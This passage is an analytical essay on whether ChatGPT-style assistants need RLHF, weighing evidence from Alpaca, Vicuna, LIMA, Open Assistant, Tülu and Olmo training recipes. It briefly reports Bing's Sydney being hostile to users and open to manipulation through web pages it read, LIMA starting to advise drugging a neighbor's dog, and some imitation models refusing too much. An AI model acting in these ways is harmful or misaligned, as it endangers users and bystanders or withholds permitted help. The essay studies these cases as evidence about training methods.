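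Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed, and wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That is wrong, because ChatGPT also had a better base model, human demonstrations and conversational data. His better argument was that writing enough demonstrations to keep a chatbot from saying offensive things would take a lot of work, and that offensive replies had ruined earlier chatbots.

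Within weeks, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that called itself Sydney and was sometimes hostile to users. Habryka took Sydney as an example of what SFT on chat transcripts produces without RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. But this relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. One commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just done the SFT badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, and neither of those had been through RLHF. Sydney could also read web pages, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it.

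Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly and has a larger effect on how often the model gives bad ones. This would reconcile much of the disagreement. It fits Meta's observation that the worst answers disappeared first. A rare but disastrous reply would barely affect an average win rate, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public would care a great deal about such replies.

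The two sides disagreed less about the consequences than it first appeared. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano found the $10 billion plausible, given total investment of $200–500 billion. They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had brought forward the arrival of very powerful AI. Christiano thought it was one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Christiano separately guessed that Christiano's own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by a few days. Both had a stake in the answer, and no experiment on model quality could check their guesses.

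The demonstrations OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning came out of its RLHF research. According to Christiano, members of the RLHF team began applying their results to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. Labelers for InstructGPT wrote demonstrations so that RLHF would have a good model to start from. Without the RLHF project, OpenAI might not have hired those labelers or collected their answers when it did, even if the answers turned out to be more useful than RLHF itself. Other companies could have collected similar data for their own reasons, as Google did with the conversations and ratings for LaMDA.

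## Do the successes without RL depend on RL-trained teachers?

Alpaca and Vicuna, two of the best-known open assistants of early 2023, were trained with SFT and no reinforcement learning. But they were trained on answers generated by other models that had been through RLHF. This is a form of distillation, in which the model that generates the answers is the teacher. Alpaca and Vicuna may therefore have picked up the effects of RLHF from their teachers. If so, their success doesn't show that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without RLHF.

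To answer this objection, we need assistants that learned from people or from models without RLHF. One example is Self-Instruct, in which an untuned GPT-3 wrote its own training answers, but more than 40% of those answers were unacceptable. Datasets written by people provide better evidence.

### How RLHF could reach Alpaca and Vicuna

Alpaca's training depended indirectly on OpenAI's labelers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and a Stanford team then made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on 52,000 requests and that model's answers to them.

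*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reported that its model behaved much like its teacher, text-davinci-003, and cost less than $600 to reproduce. In a blind comparison of the two, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. A forum post about the release, also called *Alpaca*, took this as support for the view that RLHF improves performance but isn't essential. That conclusion doesn't account for OpenAI's use of RL to train text-davinci-003.

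The near-tie also seems to overstate how well Alpaca compares with text-davinci-003. In the AlpacaFarm study, crowdworkers preferred a LLaMA 7B trained on 52,000 Alpaca examples to text-davinci-003 40.7% of the time. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on Alpaca for the Tülu study, GPT-4 preferred its answers to text-davinci-003's 21.4% of the time.

Vicuna had a stronger teacher, ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Vicuna*, the training data was 70,000 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared on the ShareGPT website. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on them for about $300. The model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality in a test scored by GPT-4, which the developers called "fun and non-scientific". User votes were less favorable, at least for the smaller Vicuna-7B, whose Chatbot Arena rating implies that it would beat GPT-3.5-turbo about a third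 of the time.

SFT can pass on the labelers' preferences even though the student never sees a ranking. Let $\pi_T(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the student's probability. Averaged over the teacher's answers, the student's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

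The first term measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and training the student doesn't change it. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it reaches zero only when they match. Suppose RLHF has made the teacher 30 times as likely to explain the moon landing simply as to use words like "trajectory". The student's training data then contains about 30 simple explanations for every technical one, and training pushes the student toward the same ratio. In practice, students match their teachers less exactly, because they are usually trained on one answer per request and start from a weaker base model.

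One dataset in the Tülu study, Unnatural Instructions, had a teacher trained without reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002. The model trained on this dataset won 8.4% of its comparisons, while the model trained on Alpaca won 21.9%. But Alpaca's answers were also almost three times as long, so the comparison can't show how much the teacher's RLHF mattered.

### What do imitation models copy?

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much a student model learns from ChatGPT's outputs. They collected about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

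The results looked excellent at first. The team had 71 crowdworkers compare the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving these ratings, but using a larger base model kept improving them.

But training on the imitation data lowered the models' scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. LLaMA 7B fell from 17 to 10 and LLaMA 13B from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models also didn't improve on the MMLU exam or on programming.

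What they had learned was ChatGPT's style:

| How closely the answers resemble ChatGPT's | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | A second answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

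*From Gudibande and colleagues.*

By some of these measures, the student's answers resembled ChatGPT's almost as closely as ChatGPT's answers resembled each other. In one example, the team asked both models how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both wrote an overview, a list and a summary, but the student's answer was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without the relevant expertise can easily miss such errors, and the team had removed programming questions because crowdworkers couldn't check them reliably.

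The fall on Natural Questions may exaggerate the damage, because the test requires an exact match with the reference answer, and a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for its wording. The team also trained LLaMA on 6,000 factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered in a few words each, which raised the scores to 22 for the 7B model and 27 for the 13B model. Some of the gain may be knowledge, but the training answers were also short, much like FLAN's, and the test favors short answers.

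Wang and colleagues partly disagreed with the claim that imitation teaches only style. When they trained LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT, its score on school math problems rose from 14.5 to 27.0 and its programming score rose from 28.6 to 34.1. They argue that imitation data can bring large improvements if it covers a wide enough range of skills. Both teams still found a large gap between their models and ChatGPT.

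The objection is right that a student model can easily learn an assistant's manner from a teacher model, though it could also learn this from people. This manner is a large part of what FLAN and T0 lacked.

### LIMA: 1,000 examples without a teacher model

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA's training data without any answers from an assistant model. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit, and 50 academic writing tasks. They wrote the other 200 requests and answers themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. Many of these answers begin by acknowledging the question. Across all 1,000 examples, the answers average about 685 tokens, roughly ten times Alpaca's average.

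After fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on this set, they had crowdworkers compare its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts:

| LIMA's opponent | LIMA's answer judged equal or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

*From Zhou and colleagues. The figures include ties, so they are not win rates.*

LIMA's result against text-davinci-003 is impressive but doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models have different base models. The team also fine-tuned LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B, on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA. So 1,000 answers from people produced a better assistant than 52,000 from a model trained with RLHF. Long answers may have helped LIMA, as they helped other models, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT works only when the answers come from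 an RL-trained teacher.

The team also graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand and found that 50% were excellent and 12% failed to meet the request. Most of these prompts resembled a training example in format, so the team assembled 20 that did not, including a request for a stand-up routine about a power company. LIMA's answers to these were excellent 45% of the time and failed 20% of the time. The test wasn't fully independent of the training data. Different groups of team members wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts and 200 of the 1,000 training prompts, but the groups had been in contact, and their prompts reflect some shared assumptions.

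LIMA could hold a conversation, though not reliably, after fine-tuning on data that contained none. In ten test conversations, it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained the model, it failed on only 1 of 46 turns.

The team used ChatGPT as the grader in its smaller experiments on data variety, quality and quantity, so a model trained with RLHF influenced those findings, though not as a teacher.

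People's preferences also helped select LIMA's data. Each Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question and have a score of at least 10, and the team chose the Reddit stories from among the most upvoted. This is a little like OpenAI's FeedME, which kept only the answers that labelers rated highest. LIMA therefore shows that training an assistant doesn't require a reward model or reinforcement learning, but not that it can be done without human judgments of which answers are good.

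Zhou and colleagues did this work after ChatGPT's release, so they may also have had it in mind when they decided how a helpful assistant should sound. But ChatGPT wasn't the only possible model for that tone, because Anthropic's researchers had written conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in 2021.

### Does fine-tuning mainly teach style?

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of consistently formatted examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

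The hypothesis would also explain why FLAN was a poor assistant despite training on far more data, since it learned the wrong format for most of what people ask. Gudibande and colleagues agree that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little knowledge. They suggest that training a weak model on a stronger model's answers may teach the weak model to guess, because it is trained to state facts it hasn't learned.

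The strict version of the hypothesis is probably too strong. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what alignment training changes is style, but argues that the ability to reason may be less superficial. LIMA also has weaknesses that a better format wouldn't obviously fix. Its developers admit that it is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer.

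This is clearest in safety. LIMA's data included 13 harmful requests with full or partial refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It usually refused when the bad intent was explicit. But when a user described a plan to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and began to give guidelines for using it. A company would probably want far more than 13 examples, or RLHF, before offering such a model to the public.

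### Why did Open Assistant do so much better than Dolly?

The Open Assistant and Dolly datasets were also written by people, yet LLaMA 13B won 58.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on Open Assistant and only 13.7% after training on Dolly. Dolly is the smaller dataset, but LIMA needed only 1,000 examples, so size is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

Dolly's answers are also much shorter than Open Assistant's, and its prompts are more than three times as long, which suggests that many of them include a passage to work from, as academic prompts do. Dolly lies between FLAN and Open Assistant in both prompt and answer length.

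Open Assistant also had unusually strict quality control for a volunteer project. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) describes how more than 13,000 volunteers wrote messages as both user and assistant, rated them and ranked competing replies. Writers earned points when others ranked their replies highly and lost points for spam. The guidelines called for polite, helpful, concise and friendly replies, and for refusals of illegal requests.

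Two safety tests from the Tülu study show the effect of those guidelines. ToxiGen prompts a model to write hateful text about groups of people, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs.

| LLaMA 13B trained on | Source of the answers | Toxic outputs on ToxiGen | Truthful and informative on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | 82.6% | 23.6% |
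| Dolly | People | 78.9% | 32.9% |
| Flan V2 | Research datasets | 61.4% | 33.4% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 58.1% | 39.8% |
| Open Assistant | People | 5.2% | 48.6% |
| ShareGPT | Various chat models | 2.5% | 60.0% |

*From Wang and colleagues.*

Alpaca's teacher was trained with RLHF, but the model trained on that teacher's answers was toxic far more often than the one trained on Open Assistant. The content of the answers seems to matter more here than whether they came from an RLHF-trained model. ChatGPT itself gave toxic outputs 27.7% of the time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the models trained on its answers refuse too much.

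The AlpacaEval comparison may favor Open Assistant a little, because 188 of the 805 instructions come from that project's own evaluation. But even if the model had won all 188, it would still have won about 45% of the rest, which is much better than Dolly.

The full Open Assistant collection has 161,443 messages, and 8,576 of them are marked as synthetic, meaning a model wrote them. If all of those were assistant replies, they would make up 12% of the replies. Kilcher and colleagues also say that some volunteers may have entered text by automated means, despite efforts to prevent copying. ChatGPT was free to use at the time, and a small number of very active volunteers wrote a large part of the collection, so a few people could have added a lot of copied text. Open Assistant is therefore weaker evidence than LIMA that human-written answers are enough, though people probably wrote most of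 its text.

The project also tried RLHF, with mixed results. Its RLHF version of LLaMA 30B was rated higher than an SFT version in head-to-head comparisons, 1068 to 979, which implies a win rate of about 62%. But it did worse at programming and no better on a set of other evaluations. Kilcher and colleagues think one reason may be that they trained their reward model on rankings of human-written messages, while OpenAI used rankings of its model's own answers.

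A later pair of models shows how hard it is to compare human and model teachers fairly. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes two versions of a model, one trained only on human-produced data and the other on a mix that included ChatGPT's output. The human-data version did worse on certain benchmarks, but the lack of a ChatGPT teacher may not be the reason, because much of its data came from academic datasets with templates.

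### What if the base model has already read ChatGPT?

A student model can also be trained on a chatbot's answers during pretraining. Since ChatGPT's release, people have posted huge numbers of its answers online, and developers pretrain new base models on web text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' output can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. It uses davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, as a relatively clean alternative.

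This weakens some of the evidence that it takes little to turn a base model into an assistant. Tests of short prompts, answers-only training and training on poems used models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. If such a model's pretraining data included thousands of ChatGPT's answers, a few examples may only need to bring out a character it has already learned. RLHF would then have contributed through the pretraining data, even though the experiment didn't use it.

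The models in LIMA and the main Tülu experiments are less likely to have learned from RL-trained models' output during pretraining, because they were built on the first LLaMA, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT's release. That data could include some output from earlier OpenAI models, but much less of that output was online. The risk is lower still for OpenAI's experiments with GPT-3 and Anthropic's 2021 prompt.

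Models trained only on old books offer a more extreme test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters, pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They turned it into a conversation partner in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on requests and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books.
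2. They had it answer new prompts and used DPO to train it on the preferences of a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge's average rating of its instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They fine-tuned it again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

Preference training made a clear difference after SFT on old manuals, at least as scored by the judge that provided the preferences. It also introduced modern habits, and after the second stage a smaller version wrote in the numbered lists of web articles. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that modern models influenced the chat version, and that an earlier project of this kind, Mr. Chatterbox, also needed their help.

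Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried harder to keep modern text out in *A Language Model from 1913*. They pretrained the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, following LIMA's recipe. Claude wrote the requests, and people checked them. Software rejected any answer containing words not in its historical source passage, apart from a short list of common function words. The team also made a version with 30 added dialogues, half from parliamentary debates and the rest from older literary and religious texts.

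The team ran an open-ended test on the 376 AlpacaEval prompts that a model without modern knowledge could plausibly answer. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of its comparisons with GPT-1900, another historical model, whose developer had fine-tuned it on answers that modern models wrote freely. TypewriterLM did nearly as well without such a teacher, though it has more than twice as many parameters. On a separate test of following precise instructions, it did significantly worse than talkie, which is larger and had preference training.

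A history quiz gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning brings out what a model already knows. When asked about events from before 1913, the base model gave correct information that wasn't already in the question 6.1% of the time. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, it did so 20.5% of the time. Few of those examples can have covered the events in the quiz, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer questions. The fine-tuned model still did poorly, however, and was far from being an assistant like ChatGPT.

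A few later facts, such as the 1964 Civil Rights Act, got into TypewriterLM's training data because some library volumes carried the wrong date. But those volumes are very unlikely to contain chatbot transcripts. The remaining modern influence came through fine-tuning, for which Claude wrote the requests and a language model helped select the answers.

Researchers could measure the effect of modern text more directly with another base model that the talkie project has released. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, this model has the same design as talkie and used the same amount of computing power for pretraining, but was trained on the modern web. Fine-tuning both models on the same old manuals would show how much pretraining on the modern web helps in making an assistant. To separate the effect of chatbot transcripts from that of other modern text, researchers would need a third model,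 pretrained on web pages from before ChatGPT.

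## Are academic tasks still used to train assistants?

Developers of open assistants still use FLAN's data, but usually as a small part of a mix. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers found that human demonstrations produced better answers than FLAN's or T0's data, but they wrote that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both kinds. In early 2023, Longpre and colleagues, who built the largest academic collection, also thought that open-ended dialogue data and human feedback were "likely additive" to their method.

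Longpre and colleagues pointed out that training on human feedback had improved open-ended answers but worsened performance on many traditional language tasks. Adding academic data might restore that performance, but training on FLAN's short answers could also make a good assistant terse again.

### What Tülu gained and lost from mixing

After training LLaMA on one dataset at a time, Wang and colleagues simply joined seven of the datasets together. The full mix contains Flan V2, CoT, Dolly, Open Assistant, GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT, and the models trained on it are the original Tülu models. LLaMA 13B had these scores:

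| Test | Flan V2 alone | ShareGPT alone | Full mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam | 50.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| School math | 20.0 | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.8 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| TyDiQA: questions about a passage, in 11 languages | 47.2 | 30.5 | 45.6 |
| Programming | 16.8 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 3.2 | 70.5 | 56.5 |
| Average | 29.8 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

*From Wang and colleagues.*

The full mix did better than ShareGPT on average but scored 14 points lower on AlpacaEval, the only one of the six tests made up of open-ended requests.

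The math gain probably came from the worked reasoning in CoT, since a model trained on CoT alone did about as well in math. On TyDiQA, the academic data mostly prevented a loss. The base model already scored 43.2, and training on ShareGPT lowered this to 30.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model lost some of its ability in other languages. Full-sentence replies also score lower on this test, which measures word overlap with a short reference answer.

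Mixing helped less with a larger base model. At 65 billion parameters, the model trained on ShareGPT alone matched or beat the full mix on every test except TyDiQA, where it scored 31.6 and the full mix scored 56.6. The full mix had a slightly higher average, 56.7 to 56.3, only because of that test. The two models tied on school math at 59.0, perhaps because the base model could already solve half of the problems.

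Flan V2 and CoT supplied about 41% of the examples in the mix but less than a tenth of the answer text. They could still strongly affect when a model stops, because short examples contain as many end markers as long ones. This may explain the 14-point drop, which seems too large for so little text to cause otherwise.

Academic data may not account for the whole loss. Models trained only on Open Assistant or GPT4-Alpaca also had lower win rates than the one trained only on ShareGPT, and the team didn't train a model on the full mix without Flan V2 and CoT. It is also unclear how much of the loss people would notice, because human raters didn't rate the ShareGPT-only model. They found 79.8% of the 65-billion-parameter Tülu model's answers acceptable, compared with 90.1% of ChatGPT's, according to *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, a 2025 dissertation by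 the study's lead author, Yizhong Wang.

### Adding T0's data to Alpaca

A cleaner test adds academic data to open-ended data and changes nothing else. A different team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), did this in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They took 20,000 examples each from P3 (the collection behind T0), Alpaca and CodeAlpaca, a set of programming requests, and tried all eight combinations of the three, including none, with two sizes of Llama 2. To measure chat ability, they had GPT-4 rate the models' answers to 1,180 requests on eight qualities, including factuality, completeness and insight.

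| Training data | Academic benchmarks, 7B | Academic benchmarks, 13B | Chat, 7B | Chat, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 58.8 | – | – |
| P3 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.2 | 60.7 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| CodeAlpaca and P3 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 56.1 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
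| All three | 57.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

*Averages over six academic benchmarks and over eight chat qualities, both out of 100. The base models couldn't follow instructions well enough for a chat score.*

Adding P3 lowered the chat score in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.2 points. It raised the benchmark average by 1.0 to 1.7 points when the mix included CodeAlpaca, but not when it was added to Alpaca alone. At the larger size, Alpaca by itself improved the benchmarks about as much as P3 did. On these tests, then, adding P3 to a chatbot trained on Alpaca made it worse at chat and brought no visible benefit.

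Still, adding P3 to the Alpaca data did much less harm than training on P3 alone. Models trained on equal numbers of P3 and Alpaca examples kept more than 80% of the advantage that Alpaca-only models had over P3-only models. They had apparently learned to give short answers to some requests and full answers to others, which a model can't learn from academic data alone.

The scores for individual qualities are consistent with academic data making answers less thorough without making them more wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model scored almost the same for logical correctness after training on P3 alone (47.2) as after training on Alpaca (47.6), but much lower for completeness (29.0 compared with 48.0). Adding P3 to Alpaca reduced insight more than any other quality at both model sizes and hardly changed logical correctness.

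GPT-4 may not have judged the qualities independently, though. It also rated the P3 model's answers less concise than the Alpaca model's, 68.6 to 81.6, which is surprising because the P3 model was trained on short targets. A poor overall impression may have lowered all the scores.

The team also varied the amount of P3 and CodeAlpaca while holding Alpaca at 20,000 examples. Benchmark scores peaked when the mix had one and a half times as much specialized data as Alpaca data. The team didn't report chat scores for these mixes, so the experiment doesn't show how much academic data makes a chatbot's answers noticeably worse. The developers of GPT4All, an open chatbot from 2023, left P3 out of its training data, apparently to improve its chat.

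Another option is to train on the two kinds of data one after the other. Flacuna, also from 2023, started with the chat model Vicuna and trained it further on FLAN data to improve its problem solving. FastChat-T5 used similar data in the opposite order, with FLAN's data first and ShareGPT conversations second. Putting the conversations last seems safer for an assistant, because later training can overwrite habits from earlier training. Some newer training recipes put much of their academic data first.

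### From Super-NaturalInstructions to Tülu 3

Yizhong Wang's dissertation covers the period in which academic tasks went from being the whole training set to only part of it. It runs from Super-NaturalInstructions through Self-Instruct to the Tülu study. Between Self-Instruct and Tülu, it presents a method for deciding which pairs of answers people should compare and which a language model can judge instead.

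Wang argues that academic tasks with instructions gave models a common format and helped them generalize to new tasks. But people expect a model to handle an immense range of requests, and collecting data by hand is too slow and expensive to cover them all. On this account, the later methods extend academic instruction tuning rather than refute it. The Tülu team left Wang's own academic dataset, Super-NaturalInstructions, out of its mix because Flan V2, which was in the mix, already contained most of the same tasks.

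*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a complete public recipe for turning Llama 3.1 into an assistant. Of the 939,344 prompts in its SFT mix, 89,982, or just under 10%, come from FLAN. Flan V2 alone made up about 20% of the first Tülu mix. The developers chose FLAN and several conversational datasets for diversity, and they list FLAN under "knowledge recall", next to data on scientific papers and tables. The rest of the mix includes math, programming, safety, other languages and 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with chatbots.

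FLAN also supplies 12,141 of the roughly 425,000 prompts for the preference training that follows. In that stage, several models write new answers to each prompt, so the answers to FLAN's questions no longer have to be academic.

The Tülu 3 team tested the effect of removing several parts of the SFT mix, using the 8-billion-parameter model:

| SFT data | Average of all tests | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
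|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | 12.4 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 |
| Without math data | 58.2 | 12.0 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 |

*From Tulu 3.*

WildChat and FLAN are about the same size in this mix. Removing WildChat cut the AlpacaEval score by about 40%, so real conversations clearly helped with open-ended requests, even in a mix that already had other chat data. The team didn't report what happens without FLAN. They removed some older datasets that they considered lower in quality but kept FLAN, which suggests that these experienced developers judged it worth including.

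Any harm FLAN does at this stage may also matter less than it did in 2023, because preference training later raised the same model's AlpacaEval score to 33.5.

### FLAN's data in midtraining

The Allen Institute for AI also builds its own base models, called OLMo, and publishes their training data. It uses far more academic data for these models than for Tülu 3. After ordinary pretraining on trillions of tokens, an OLMo model goes through midtraining, a shorter stage meant to improve particular abilities by training on carefully selected text. SFT and preference training come afterwards.

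*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell which texts a model was trained on, lists FLAN in the midtraining data for OLMo 2. The FLAN pool had 17 billion tokens, about 70 times as many as Google used to tune the original FLAN model. The developers drew three mixes from the full data. FLAN made up about 17% of each of the two smaller mixes and 11% of the largest, which included the whole pool twice.

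*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a smaller share for the next generation:

| Recipe | Stage | Data from FLAN | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (2023) | SFT | 100,000 examples | 20% |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT | 89,982 prompts | 10% |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Preference training | 12,141 prompts | 3% |
| OLMo 2 (2024) | Midtraining, 100-billion-token mix | 17.0 billion tokens | 17% |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Midtraining, 100-billion-token mix | 5.0 billion tokens | 5% |

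*Shares for Tülu and Tülu 3 calculated from the number of examples or prompts; the others are shares of tokens.*

Newer synthetic data has taken over some of FLAN's role. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has almost 14 billion tokens of question-answering data that language models wrote, for example by turning Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. It also has 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data.

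It makes sense to use academic tasks in midtraining. A base model that has practiced answering questions about passages may keep that skill through later training, while SFT and preference training still determine how long and how friendly its answers are. Midtraining also normally teaches a model to predict the whole text, including the prompt, so the model can learn from FLAN's long passages themselves, whereas SFT uses them only as context for predicting a few words of answer.

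The Olmo 3 team chose to leave the chat format until after midtraining. When they included Tülu 3's data in midtraining with chat markup, the model printed the special tokens in its answers, and its score on school math fell from 49.4 to 0. Most of the drop occurred because the scoring software couldn't read the answers, but the team switched to plain blank lines between messages anyway.

### Does FLAN's data still help?

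The Olmo 3 team kept some of FLAN's data because they found in small experiments that it improved question answering, though they don't give the size of the improvement. To test a dataset with little compute, they usually trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text.

They do report numbers for a larger test, in which they removed all the instruction data and all the "thinking traces" (long worked solutions written by language models). They kept the total amount of training at 100 billion tokens.

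| Midtraining mix | Average | Math | Questions with written answers | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With instruction data and thinking traces | 50.7 | 48.7 | 68.1 | 75.7 |
| Without either | 48.8 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 74.0 |

*From Olmo 3.*

Scores fell in every category the team measured, including programming. The largest drop was in math, where thinking traces are the more likely cause, while FLAN could explain some of the smaller drops in question answering. The experiment can't separate their effects. It also tests the base model rather than the assistant. The team fine-tuned models from some of their midtraining mixes to check whether improvements lasted, but they don't report a fine-tuned result for the mix without instruction data.

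Another problem is that FLAN and many of the tests are both made from research datasets, so they can overlap. When the Olmo 3 team searched its midtraining data for test questions, FLAN was one of the worst sources. Some datasets contained complete validation or test sets, reformatted with templates. For DROP, the reading test on which InstructGPT had done worse than GPT-3, the team removed more than 60,000 training examples from sources such as FLAN.

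Scores on DROP and on SQuAD, another reading test, fell substantially when the team removed the overlapping material from the whole mix. Some of the earlier scores may therefore have come from memorized answers. But the team also removed legitimate training examples, so the models had less practice at that kind of task. On school math, removing the leaked questions improved the score, probably because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.
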